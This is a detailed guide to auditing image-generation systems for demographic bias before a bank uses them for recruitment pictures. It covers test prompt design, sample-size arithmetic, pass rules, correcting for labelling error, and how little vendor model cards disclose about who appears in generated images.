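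### The prompts

Test prompts should be a sample of the prompts that staff will use, run through the same image system with the same settings. Before launch there may be no log of prompts, so the bank can instead collect last year's briefs to photographers and searches of stock-photo sites, or ask a few recruiters to write requests for current vacancies. It should then sample from these at random. If half of all manager pictures come from three standard templates, those templates should supply half the test.

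Simpler prompts produce cleaner research, but the results may not apply to the images the bank publishes. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a 2026 audit, tested two commercial generators with four phrases, such as "a person, photorealistic", and ran each phrase 400 times per generator. This is a good way to measure the default person a generator produces when nothing else is specified, which was the audit's aim. But the bank never publishes a picture of a person with no job and no surroundings, and skew can change as a prompt gains detail.

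The setting described in a prompt can even hide the attribute being measured. One of the five prompts in *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) described a doctor performing surgery, and measured gender bias on it was close to zero for one older model. *T2I-BiasBench* attributes this to surgical masks and gowns, which cover the cues a labeller relies on, and presents the effect as a way to reduce bias. It is at least as likely that the skew remained and the labeller couldn't see it. The bank would have the same problem with a prompt for "a manager seen from behind".

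*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on changing the surroundings. It used 18 prompts for each of 92 occupations, 1,656 in all. Some prompts gave only the job, some placed the person in a fitting scene, and others used an unrelated scene, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Four image models each made ten pictures per prompt, 66,240 in total. Software then labelled 30 features of each picture, including gender, clothing, objects, lighting and camera angle.

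In the examples the researchers report, gender hardly changed between settings. Nurses were women in 99% of pictures from all four models, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. The scene around the person and the framing changed more. A prompt with only a job title may therefore be enough to reveal a very strong gender default, but a test for stereotyped settings needs realistic scenes. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate stable associations. For a job with a weaker default, perhaps branch manager, gender could vary more with the surroundings.

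Kolli and colleagues also scored how concentrated each feature was. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the labels' entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread) to the maximum entropy. An even split between two labels scores 0, an 80/20 split scores 0.28, and a single label scores 1. When they pooled all occupations, the average score rose from 0.452 with no scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes. When they scored each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

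Both results are correct. If every nurse is a woman and every mechanic a man, each occupation scores 1 for gender, but a pool with equal numbers of each scores 0. Unrelated scenes made the occupations look more alike without making each one more uniform on average. A company could support either conclusion about whether context makes bias worse by choosing which figure to quote, so the bank has to decide before the test whether to pool its prompts. The researchers also stress that the score measures only concentration. A high score can reflect something other than stereotyping, such as welders always wearing gloves.

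If the bank's adverts show objects, its prompts should include them too. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five image models on eight everyday products, including cars, laptops and sofas. Each product had one prompt that named no buyer and nine that named a group, such as "car for women". The prompts excluded people from the picture. Each prompt produced 20 pictures from each model, for a total of 8,000, and software labelled eight features of each picture.

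In 852 cases, or 26.6%, all 20 pictures shared the same value for a feature. For example, FLUX.2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold. The count somewhat overstates the stereotyping, because it covers features such as background lighting and whether the product carries any text. It also includes products that matched the model's default. GPT Image-1 drew only sedans for middle-aged buyers, but it did the same when the prompt named no buyer. By a stricter count in the same paper, naming a group replaced one dominant value with another in 109 cases. That is still enough to matter to a bank that might ask for "a debit card for young women", and an audit that labelled only people would miss all 109.

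Wording also made a difference. When Choi and colleagues replaced "for women" with "targeted at women", and did the same for other groups, the pictures became 6.6% more uniform by their measure. "Designed for" reduced the differences between groups by 10.6%. Kolli and colleagues found that 93% of the associations they tested didn't change significantly when they reworded the prompt, but the average label in that test appeared in only about 1% of pictures, so the test had little chance of detecting a change. The safest course is to audit with prompts exactly as staff write them, including any clumsy wording.

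*MineTheGap* describes software that searches for prompts likely to produce biased pictures. In a user study with 1,200 responses, people consistently judged pictures from these prompts more biased than pictures from random ones. The bank should run some prompts like these to find its worst cases, but it mustn't mix them into the estimate for ordinary use. For example, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of pictures from IMPLICIT-Bench's open prompts. That rate doesn't measure ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues kept only 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes, choosing those in which that model already leaned toward the stereotype.

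### The number of pictures

If 30 of 100 managers in a test are women, the system's true rate is probably not exactly 30%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 9 percentage points either way. The Wilson method, which is slightly more accurate, gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%. The bank couldn't tell from this test whether women appear in a quarter of its pictures or in more than a third. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

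Comparing two models takes more still. Suppose one truly draws 30% women and another 40%, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of pictures per model is:

n = [(1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ 0.10]²

To tell a rate of 30% from one of 40% (an average of 0.35 and a gap of 0.10), the bank would need about 356 pictures from each model. To tell 30% from 35%, it would need nearly 1,400 from each.

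Rare failures require a different calculation. Suppose the bank also worries about demeaning pictures, and a reviewer finds none in 300. When a reviewer finds no failures in n pictures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the true rate could still be near 1%. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures the bank generates in a year would include 500 demeaning ones. To rule out more than 50 a year, the reviewer would have to find none in about 3,000 pictures, and the test prompts would have to resemble the year's work.

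All these figures assume that the pictures are independent, which is seldom true. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble one another, so the fiftieth picture of "a senior branch manager in a suit" adds little to the first 49. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-prompt correlation, which is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if every picture from a prompt shows the same thing. With m pictures per prompt and correlation r, the bank divides its total by 1 + (m − 1) × r to find the equivalent number of independent pictures.

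Suppose the correlation between pictures from the same prompt is 0.2, a value the bank should check in a small trial. Ten prompts with 50 pictures each make 500 pictures, but these give only as much information as about 46 independent pictures (500 ÷ 10.8). The margin of error for a 30% result grows from 4 points to 13. Making more pictures from the same ten prompts hardly helps, because they can never give more information than 50 independent pictures (10 ÷ 0.2). A hundred prompts with five pictures each cost the same to generate and give as much information as about 278 independent pictures.

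Research benchmarks vary widely in how many prompts they use and how many pictures they generate for each. Jaiswal and colleagues used one prompt per topic, with 100 pictures from each open model and 15 from Gemini, so their result for doctors applies only to one sentence about surgery. The 2025 benchmark in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* uses many prompts with ten pictures each, for a total of 10,240 pictures per model. Luo and colleagues, with 47,040 prompts, found that making one picture per prompt instead of eight changed their overall scores by less than 1%. With that many prompts, extra pictures of each are almost no help in measuring an overall score.

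Making more pictures per prompt helps when judging a single prompt. A prompt that is equally likely to produce a man or a woman will produce five people of the same sex about 6% of the time, so among 100 such prompts, around six would look completely skewed by chance. Dai and colleagues chose their scenes using three pictures per prompt. When they made new pictures for 300 of the chosen scenes, only 61% still leaned toward the stereotype, and chance in the first round probably explains part of the drop. The bank could use 100 prompts with five pictures each to estimate the overall share, then make 20 or more pictures from each of its few standard templates.

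The bank's checklist item called for 20 pictures from each of 20 prompts. By the same arithmetic, with a correlation of 0.2, those 400 pictures give about as much information as 83 independent ones. A system that drew equal numbers of women and men on average across all recruiters' prompts would still fall outside the 45% to 55% limit in roughly a third of tests, depending on which prompts the bank drew. Comparing two models with five pictures per prompt would take about 640 pictures from each, rather than the 356 given by the simple formula. Running the same prompts through both models can reduce that number, because differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

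Finally, the plan must cover requests that produce no usable picture. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21% of the open prompts. Choi and colleagues found that 56% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL broke an instruction, for example by including people or several products, which made the model look more varied than it was. The bank should set the number of requests in advance and report refusals and unusable pictures separately, rather than replace them until it has 500 good ones.

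### The pass rule

An audit can measure the distance from equal shares without establishing whether that distance is acceptable. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which means choosing an ideal and measuring the gap from it, from "threshold fairness", which adds a limit and a rule for passing or failing. Most of the work they reviewed uses only target fairness. They argue that this is fine for exploring a problem, but that anyone who claims a system is fair enough to approve needs a limit, fixed in advance, that allows for sampling and labelling error.

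Choosing how wide to set the limits requires a judgment about harm, and statistics can only show the consequences of a given width. Limits of five percentage points either side are demanding. Smith and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 study, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came that close to US workforce figures. The bank might decide to accept between 40% and 60% women in pictures of managers, given how many other pictures an applicant will see.

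The bank must then decide whether a system passes when the test is inconclusive. Under a lenient rule, the system passes unless the test proves a skew, which gives the vendor a reason to run a small test. If 6 of 20 pictures show women, the share is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Since that includes 50%, the vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant gender skew". Under a strict rule, the system passes only if the whole interval lies within the bank's limits. The system would then nearly always fail a small test, so the vendor has a reason to pay for a larger one. The strict rule is better before launch, because the bank can still choose another system.

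With 100 prompts of five pictures each and the same correlation of 0.2, the strict rule requires that about 46% to 54% of the managers in the test be women. A truly balanced system would pass about 83% of the time, and one whose true share of women was 40% would pass about 2% of the time. The bank can calculate both pass rates before it generates any pictures, and if the rate for a balanced system is too low, it should add prompts.

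Running more tests also raises the chance that a system fails at least one. A bank that checks gender, age and skin tone for several jobs can easily reach 20 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of finding a skew where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under the strict rule, a system with an 83% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only about 2% of the time.

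Requiring stronger evidence from each test reduces false alarms. Dividing the 5% cutoff by 20 gives 0.25%, which brings the overall risk back to about 5% but requires more pictures. Choi and colleagues used a 1% cutoff for 360 comparisons between products with and without a named buyer. For each comparison, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They found 269 significant results, where chance would account for three or four, so a reader can trust the overall pattern even though some individual results may be false alarms.

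More simply, the bank can choose one main test, the share of women among managers, and base the launch decision on that alone. If any of the other 19 tests gives a bad result, the bank follows up with a new test on new pictures. This works only if the bank chooses the main test before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could always argue that a test the system passed was the important one.

Some results will be inconclusive. If 44% of the managers are women, the interval runs from about 38% to 50%, which neither satisfies the strict rule nor shows that the true rate is outside the limits. The plan should allow for this, for example with one further batch of 100 new prompts and a slightly stricter limit for the combined result, because a second attempt makes passing by luck more likely. Until the system passes, recruiters keep using photographs. A pass is valid only until the vendor changes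 the system.

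## Labelling the images and reading the scores

To apply its pass rule, the bank needs to know how many of the 500 managers in its test pictures are women, so a person or a program has to label each picture. Some labels will be wrong, and making more pictures doesn't remove the error, because the labeller makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new ones.

A generated manager has no gender identity or ancestry, so a label can only record how the figure looks. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three people labelled each generated video, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among their options, and the majority decided the label. The researchers stress that nobody can determine a person's gender or racial identity from appearance alone, so their labels record perceptions. The bank should arguably measure perception too, since applicants also see only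 the picture. But the result then depends on who labels the images and which answers they can give. If the only options are "man" and "woman", the labels can't record that a manager looks like neither.

### Four ways to label a picture

The simplest method is to have people label the pictures. If three people each spend ten seconds on each of the bank's 500 pictures, the labelling takes about four hours of work in total. This method assumes that the labellers see roughly what the bank's audience would see, and that they agree with one another.

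Labellers agree much more on some attributes than on others. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), people labelled figures in videos made by OpenAI's Sora 2. They always agreed on gender, but kappa was only 0.53 for race and 0.20 for apparent social class, so the researchers left both out of their analysis. A high percentage of agreement can mean little when the pictures are all alike. The labellers agreed on age 89% of the time, yet kappa was 0.38, because nearly all the figures looked 20 to 30 and anyone who always gave that answer would usually have been right.

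Face classifiers are programs, trained on labelled photographs of faces, that find a face in an image, crop it and assign it to a category. Their labels are reliable only if the face is visible, generated faces resemble the training photographs, and gender, race or age can be read from a face at all. FairFace, a widely used classifier, has a reported accuracy of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, according to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026). Because a face classifier processes only the face, the bank can't use it to determine which of two people is the manager and which is the customer.

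A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can answer that kind of question. The bank could ask, "Does the person behind the desk look like a man or a woman, or is it unclear?" The model can also label clothing, objects and settings. Relying on these labels assumes that the model interprets the question as the bank meant it and answers from what is visible, without filling gaps with stereotypes.

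Embedding similarity labels an image by comparing lists of numbers. CLIP, a model that links words to images, turns the picture into one list and phrases such as "a photo of a woman" into others, and the closest phrase becomes the label. Some phrase is always the closest, so CLIP assigns a label even when the picture is unclear. The label also depends on how the phrases are worded. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to look for glasses, but it tended to choose the more general phrase "a photo of a person". It missed about half the people wearing glasses in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL.

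### How labelling errors distort a count

Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated images of managers show people who look like women. The labeller identifies 95% of the women and 90% of the men correctly. It finds 190 of the women but also labels 80 of the 800 men as women, so it reports 270 women, or 27%. It labelled 91% of the images correctly and still overstated the share of women by more than a third. There are four times as many men as women, so mistakes about men add far more to the count than mistakes about women take away.

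Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, set out the relationship. If p is the true share of women, a is the proportion of women labelled correctly and b is the proportion of men labelled correctly, then:

reported share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported share + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.27 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.17 ÷ 0.85, which is 0.20. The size of the error depends on the true mix. With equal numbers of women and men, the same labeller would report 52.5% women, an error of 2.5 points. The labeller would also understate progress, reporting a real rise from 20% to 30% as a rise from 27% to 35.5%.

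Teo and his co-authors tested how much this matters by paying people to label thousands of generated faces and comparing their labels with those from software. Even a classifier with about 97% accuracy misstated one gender's share by 5% of its true value. Their correction, which uses the same relationship, cut the error to 0.6%. Some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, which are smaller than the uncorrected error in these tests.

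The correction fails if the error rates are wrong. Suppose the bank takes 95% and 90% from a published test, but on its own pictures the labeller correctly labels 95% of the women and 95% of the men. If the true share of women is 20%, the labeller will report 23% and the formula will turn that into 15%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

The formula also breaks down when the labeller is poor. If a and b are both 0.5, the labeller is guessing and the formula divides by zero. If both are 0.6, it divides by 0.2, which turns a sampling margin of 4 points into one of 20. If the reported share is below the rate at which the labeller mistakes men for women, the corrected share is negative. That can happen by chance in a small test, but it may also mean that the labeller's error rates on these pictures differ from those used in the formula.

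The labeller's two error rates may also differ between prompts. A labeller that relies on long hair and make-up could label cashiers accurately but often mislabel women managers in suits, so the bank should check the error rates for each job separately. If there are more than two categories, the bank needs a table of how often the labeller mistakes each group for each of the others.

The bank should estimate these rates by having people label a sample of its own pictures that includes enough from each group. If 20% of the pictures show women, a random sample of 100 would include only about 20 women. If the software labelled 19 of them correctly, its true accuracy on women could be from about 76% to 99%. For a launch test of 500 pictures, having people label all of them is easier. Software becomes worthwhile when the bank has tens of thousands of pictures to check.

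### Checks of automated labels against people

Gaintseva and colleagues developed a method for varying the people in generated pictures and wanted to know whether CLIP measured its effect correctly. Two people in their laboratory labelled 600 pictures from the image models Stable Diffusion XL and SANA, without knowing which ones the method had altered. They gave each picture one label, for gender, race or glasses. They almost always agreed on gender and glasses, and they agreed on race about 80% of the time.

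CLIP's gender labels matched those of the two human labellers in at least 97% of pictures, but its race labels matched in only about half. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, matched one person's race labels 95% of the time and the other's 83% to 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o's labels as the standard for a larger set of about 1,600 pictures per image generator and attribute. Of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP gave the same label to 26% in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 5% in SANA's. It often labelled the others Latino or Asian.

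These errors changed the results. Before the researchers altered Stable Diffusion XL, the average gap between each racial group's share and an equal share was 14.5 percentage points according to CLIP and 24.3 according to GPT-4o. Their method reduced this gap by 35% according to CLIP and 65% according to GPT-4o. The errors made the researchers' own method look worse, but a different labeller's errors could just as easily make a method look better. GPT-4o's figures are incomplete because the researchers left out the roughly one-fifth of pictures for which it marked race as uncertain.

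CLIP did much better in another test. For *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), researchers prompted two image models for people of a specified race and gender, then checked whether three labellers' answers matched the prompt. CLIP and FairFace matched it on race 95% to 96% of the time and on gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace, another face classifier, matched it 88% of the time on race and 93% on gender.

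The categories may explain part of the difference. The second test used four racial groups, while Gaintseva and colleagues used five, including Latino, the label CLIP often gave to White people. Prompts that name a racial group probably also produce clear-cut examples of it, which are easier to label than the people who appear when a prompt leaves race open. CLIP was 95% accurate on race for one set of pictures but much less accurate for another, so the bank can't assume that a paper's accuracy figure applies to pictures of branch managers.

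Labelling is harder still when the question is whether a picture is stereotyped. For IMPLICIT-Bench, Dai and colleagues had twelve student volunteers and two vision-language models rate the same 300 pictures from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extreme stereotype). For race, gender, profession and age, each model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match. For the remaining categories, which included religion, disability, nationality and social class, the correlation was 0.51 for one model and 0.60 for the other. The volunteers also agreed less among themselves on some of these categories, so part of the difficulty is that people judge the same picture differently. This second group had only 72 pictures, too few to say much about any one category.

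Some of the disagreements were extreme. One prompt asked for a person driving a golf cart at a resort, without mentioning race. The volunteers gave the resulting picture 4.25 for racial stereotyping, and one of the models gave it 0. Another picture showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The volunteers gave it 0.42 for gender stereotyping, while both models gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine.

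A model's scores can correlate highly with people's and still be wrong. If a model rated every picture one point higher than people did, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking correct, but too many pictures would fail against a fixed limit. Dai and colleagues also tried a third model. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with the volunteers' scores, and its average for pictures from open prompts was about half that of one of the first two models.

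The choice of labeller also affected their headline result, that Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of pictures from open prompts. That figure came from one vision-language model, and GPT-5.4 labelled 37% of the same pictures as showing the stereotype. The two labellers almost never gave opposite answers, but GPT-5.4 was much more likely to label a picture as showing neither the stereotype nor its opposite. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting results from labellers in at least two model families, along with how often they agree.

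Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared bias scores with the opinions of ordinary users. Visitors to their website saw pictures of the same occupation from two of five image models, all now several versions old, and voted on which set was less biased. Over 459 comparisons, users ranked DALL·E 3 as the least biased, and it also had the most even mix of gender and ethnicity. But among people voting on English prompts, Midjourney v6.1 came slightly ahead, even though 70% of the faces it generated were White, compared with 43% for DALL·E 3.

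This doesn't show that users failed to notice the skew. Midjourney's small lead in the ratings implies it would win about 52% of direct contests with DALL·E 3, and only 251 comparisons used English prompts. The researchers also defined bias for this vote relative to society's expectations, whereas the scores measured distance from equal shares. A user who expected most accountants to be White might reasonably have preferred Midjourney. A bank that asks customers whether its adverts look biased will have the same problem unless it tells them what to compare the adverts with.

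### When automated and human scores moved apart

Generated people tend to be better-looking than real ones, and counting the women and men in the images doesn't reveal this. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in 27 image systems released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts combined a racial, ethnic or national term, a sex and one of eight jobs, such as "Nigerian", "female" and "lawyer", though some left one of these out. None mentioned looks. They compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that score attractiveness. The two main programs were trained on people's ratings of faces, and the third on labels from celebrity photographs.

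On both main measures, 24 of the 27 systems produced faces that scored higher than the photographs. The average gap was 1.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.94 on the other (a standard deviation describes how widely scores typically vary). But the gap seemed to be closing. It shrank with each new release from OpenAI and Midjourney, and when the researchers averaged all three programs, faces from three recent Google and xAI systems scored the same as the photographs or lower.

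The researchers then asked 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7, with about 20 people rating each face. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 systems with at least ten rated pictures scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points, including the three that had seemed to have no gap. The human ratings also showed a different trend across releases:

| Release | Gap from photographs, automated (standard deviations) | Gap from photographs, human (points out of 7) |
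|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 1.81 |

A company with only the automated scores would conclude that the people in both vendors' images were becoming more ordinary-looking. Human ratings of attractiveness barely changed for OpenAI's faces, with a small drop that could be due to chance, and rose for Midjourney's. Each release had only 20 to 59 rated pictures, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Midjourney's from v6 to v8.

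The programs' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.48 to 0.61. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.50 in advance for their primary program, which fell just short, so they relied on human ratings for any claim about how attractive people find the faces. They suggest that programs trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a labeller can become less accurate each time a vendor improves its image model, and the bank would have to recheck the labeller after every major release.

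The audit also found that, in all 27 systems, faces from prompts for White people scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. The scoring programs might themselves be biased towards White faces, so the researchers also ran them on the photographs. On one program's scale, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 points among the photographs and 0.61 among the generated faces. On the other program's scale, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.74. A constant bias would have produced equal gaps, so the programs' bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The bank can check any labeller the same way, by running it on real photographs first.

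The two programs disagreed on gender, with one slightly favouring men and the other favouring women by nearly a full standard deviation. Attractiveness also has no correct value to check against, and all the human raters were American, so these scores don't show how the faces would look to applicants in Dublin.

### The hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether seeing such faces changes how people judge real job applicants. They asked 570 American adults to assess candidates for a customer success associate job. Each participant saw eight profiles with real photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. These profiles were mixed with those of twelve other candidates, whose real photographs and written qualifications were the same for every participant.

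Participants who saw AI-generated faces put 72.5% of those twelve candidates forward for an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only unretouched photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect, and participants who saw them put 78.2% of the candidates forward.

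The researchers chose AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive (an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces), so ordinary output might have a smaller effect or none. The two sets of faces also differed in ethnic mix and polish, so attractiveness may not be the cause. The evidence for a difference in interview rates is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce one at least as large in about 4% of such experiments. The study covered one job and one sitting, and the effect didn't clearly grow as people saw more AI-generated faces.

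It still gives the bank a reason to care about more than the number of women. Its recruiters choose generated faces for the careers page and may then assess real applicants the same afternoon. If the effect carries over to their work, it could disadvantage those applicants even when the page shows a balanced mix of people.

### Averages that hide stereotyping

Pooling jobs can hide stereotyping. In the earlier example, the nurses are all women and an equal number of mechanics are all men, so the pooled images look perfectly balanced. The bank should instead measure each job's gap from an equal share, ignore its direction, and then average the gaps. In the example, both gaps are 50 percentage points, so the average is also 50, the largest possible.

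Real image models show the same pattern. In the EquiSteer check, people labelled 50 pictures that the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL made across eight occupations. Women appeared in 42% of them, only 8 points from an equal share. When Gaintseva and colleagues measured each occupation separately in a larger set, the average gap was 38 points. They labelled that set with CLIP, whose gender labels were reliable.

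An overall figure can also improve while the stereotyping stays the same. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Between the oldest and the newest, the share of men fell from 77.0% to 70.1%, but the average gap per occupation hardly changed, from 28.9 points to 29.1. The newest model drew more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models. DeepFace supplied the gender labels, and one researcher checked 50 of them and found 48 correct. That sample is large enough to trust a very large skew, but too small to measure error rates for women and men separately.

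The average gap can hide a large gap in one job. If 19 jobs are perfectly balanced and one shows only men, the average is only 2.5 points, so the bank should also report the job with the largest gap. The average also won't reach zero in practice, because small samples rarely split exactly in half. A system equally likely to draw a woman or a man would have an average gap of about 9 points with 20 pictures per job, and about 19 points with four.

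In the BAFIS results, DALL·E 3 drew about as many women as men overall, but its average deviation from equal shares was 0.195, or 19.5 percentage points. Klassert and colleagues made four pictures per prompt, so if they scored each prompt separately, chance could account for much of that deviation.

Counting one attribute at a time can also hide a gap. If 250 of the bank's pictures of managers show White women and the other 250 show Black men, the set is balanced by gender and between Black and White people, but it includes no Black women.

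### Questions to ask about a reported score

Suppose a manager at the bank receives a slide that reads "49% women, labelled by software with 97% accuracy". The slide could be accurate even if every branch manager in the pictures were a man. Before relying on a figure like this, the manager should ask:

- What did the labeller look at, and which answers could it give? A face classifier can't detect a stereotyped setting, and a labeller with no "unclear" option has to guess.
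- Who checked the labels, and on which pictures? The check should use the same version of the image system and the same kinds of prompts, and it should give a separate error rate for each group.
- Would another labeller give a similar result? If one finds stereotypes in 52% of pictures and another in 37%, the report should include both figures.
- How many pictures were there, and what was the reference mix? A difference of two points means little if sampling or labelling error could produce it.
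- What happened to refusals, pictures without a clear face and "unclear" answers? Leaving them out can remove the hardest cases.
- Does the figure combine several jobs? If so, ask for the result for each job, starting with the worst.
- Did the same labeller score the pictures before and after a change, and did anyone recheck its accuracy on the new ones? Otherwise the labeller's errors may have changed while the pictures stayed as skewed as before.
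- Does the score measure the harm the bank is worried about, such as women managers looking less senior than the men?

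## Choosing an image model and checking the vendor's claims

A company can use the same audit to choose between image systems. The bank would draw up a shortlist, read what each vendor publishes, run the same test on each system and record exactly what it tested. It would then sign a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes. Vendor documents and published rankings can narrow the shortlist, but they seldom show who appears when a recruiter asks for a branch manager, so the bank should base its choice on its own test.

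Practical needs determine most of the shortlist. The bank needs realistic pictures of people, a way to tell which version of the model made each one, and preferably access to the prompt if the system rewrites it. Suppose four candidates remain: the current image systems from OpenAI and Google, Adobe's Firefly, and an open model that the bank would run on its own servers. The open model can't change unless the bank changes it, but the bank would have to supply its own safety filters and technical staff.

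### What vendors publish about bias

Vendors describe their products in documents called system cards or model cards. To count as evidence about bias, a card should include the test prompts, the standard used and the results. If the vendor says it has fixed a problem, the card should also include figures from before and after the fix.

OpenAI's current system, Images 2.6, dates from 4 November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The index page *Deployment safety* lists a system card for it that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The bank should search that card for any count of the people shown. The card for the previous version, Images 2.5, has none.

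The 2.5 card is thorough about other matters. It compares the new models with Images 2.0, reports significance tests of the differences, and lists the method's limits. Unsafe pictures reached the user in 1.64% of tests with Images 2.0 and 1.09% with the better of the two new models, a difference the card reports as not statistically significant.

A vendor's figures may not be comparable from one card to the next, and comparing percentages from different vendors is riskier still. In April, OpenAI reported that its safeguards missed 27 unsafe pictures among 3,112 made by Images 2.0 in standard mode, or 0.9%. The later card gives 1.64% for Images 2.0, presumably because the test had changed.

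Google sells Gemini 3.1 Flash Image under the name Nano Banana 2. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), mostly reports which pictures people preferred, using ratings like those of chess players. The model's overall rating is 1,073, against 1,047 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. By the usual chess formula, people would prefer Google's picture about 54% of the time. These ratings don't measure who appears in the pictures. A fault could even raise a model's rating, since people may prefer pictures of attractive people, and the audit by Alvero and colleagues found that most generators draw unusually attractive people.

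The card names several kinds of safety review but gives no results on the people shown in generated images. Its only diversity check covers the style of non-photographic images, and its known limitations include blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but not bias. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying model, for more on safety, so the bank would have to read that too. The bank would also need the card for Nano Banana 2.1, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 6 October 2026.

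Some model cards mention a relevant test. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialised teams independent of the developers evaluated that older model on content safety and "representation". This establishes that a test took place, and the bank could reasonably ask for its prompts and figures.

Adobe has written more than the other two about who appears in its pictures. Its *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* reports that Adobe teams assessed over 25,000 prompts, 50,000 images and 3,700 pieces of feedback on Firefly. A later account, *Building with everyone is just building better*, gives a total of over 200,000 images and prompts. In it, Adobe admits that early versions often showed a limited set of identities for "CEO" or "doctor", and says Firefly's output is now more inclusive.

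Neither account includes the list of prompts, a standard for passing, or the share of any group before and after the work. The totals show only how much testing was done. A random sample of 50,000 independent pictures would give the share of women to within about half a percentage point, so too little testing doesn't explain the missing figures. Adobe does print grids of pictures, including 88 pictures for "portrait of a human being" that show people of many ages and ethnicities. These show that the system can produce varied people, but not how often it does, unless Adobe chose the pictures at random.

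Adobe's first account describes a form of debiasing that sets the mix of race or skin tone by region, so that a prompt such as "woman" returns people typical of the place where the user is. If Firefly applies this to the bank's requests, the London and Dublin offices could get different people from the same prompt, so the bank should run the test from both.

After a complaint that "drag queen" didn't reliably produce pictures, Adobe wrote a set of test prompts about gender identity and used it to train the model. That is a sensible way to fix a gap, but good results on those prompts are then weak evidence of how the model handles others. The bank should therefore keep its audit prompts private until it has finished testing.

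Adobe's *Building responsible generative AI solutions for the new creative era* (2024) describes the company's process in seven steps, from an ethics assessment to customer feedback. The process includes a review board that "may" carry out a final review. The document is evidence that Adobe has a procedure, but it gives no test results.

| Document | Prompts | Standard | Results on who appears | Before-and-after figures | What a buyer can conclude |
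|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 card | Type described, no list | OpenAI's content policy | None | For unsafe pictures only | Few forbidden pictures got through in this test. Skew is unknown. |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card | Categories only | Viewers' preferences and Google's content policy | None | For picture quality only | People prefer its pictures to those of the first Nano Banana. Skew is unknown. |
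| Adobe, the two accounts of Firefly testing | Totals and a few examples | None stated | Sample grids, no counts | None | Adobe worked on representation. The size of the effect is unknown. |

Amazon calls its equivalent documents AI service cards. If the bank adds an Amazon model to the list, it should look for the same four things in that model's card.

A missing figure doesn't mean that a vendor's pictures are skewed, or that the vendor never measured them. The bank should ask each vendor for the share of women by job, along with the prompts, the labelling method, the version and the date. With all this, the bank may be able to rule out a clearly unsuitable model without testing it, but it would still have to test the one it chose.

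### The transparency index

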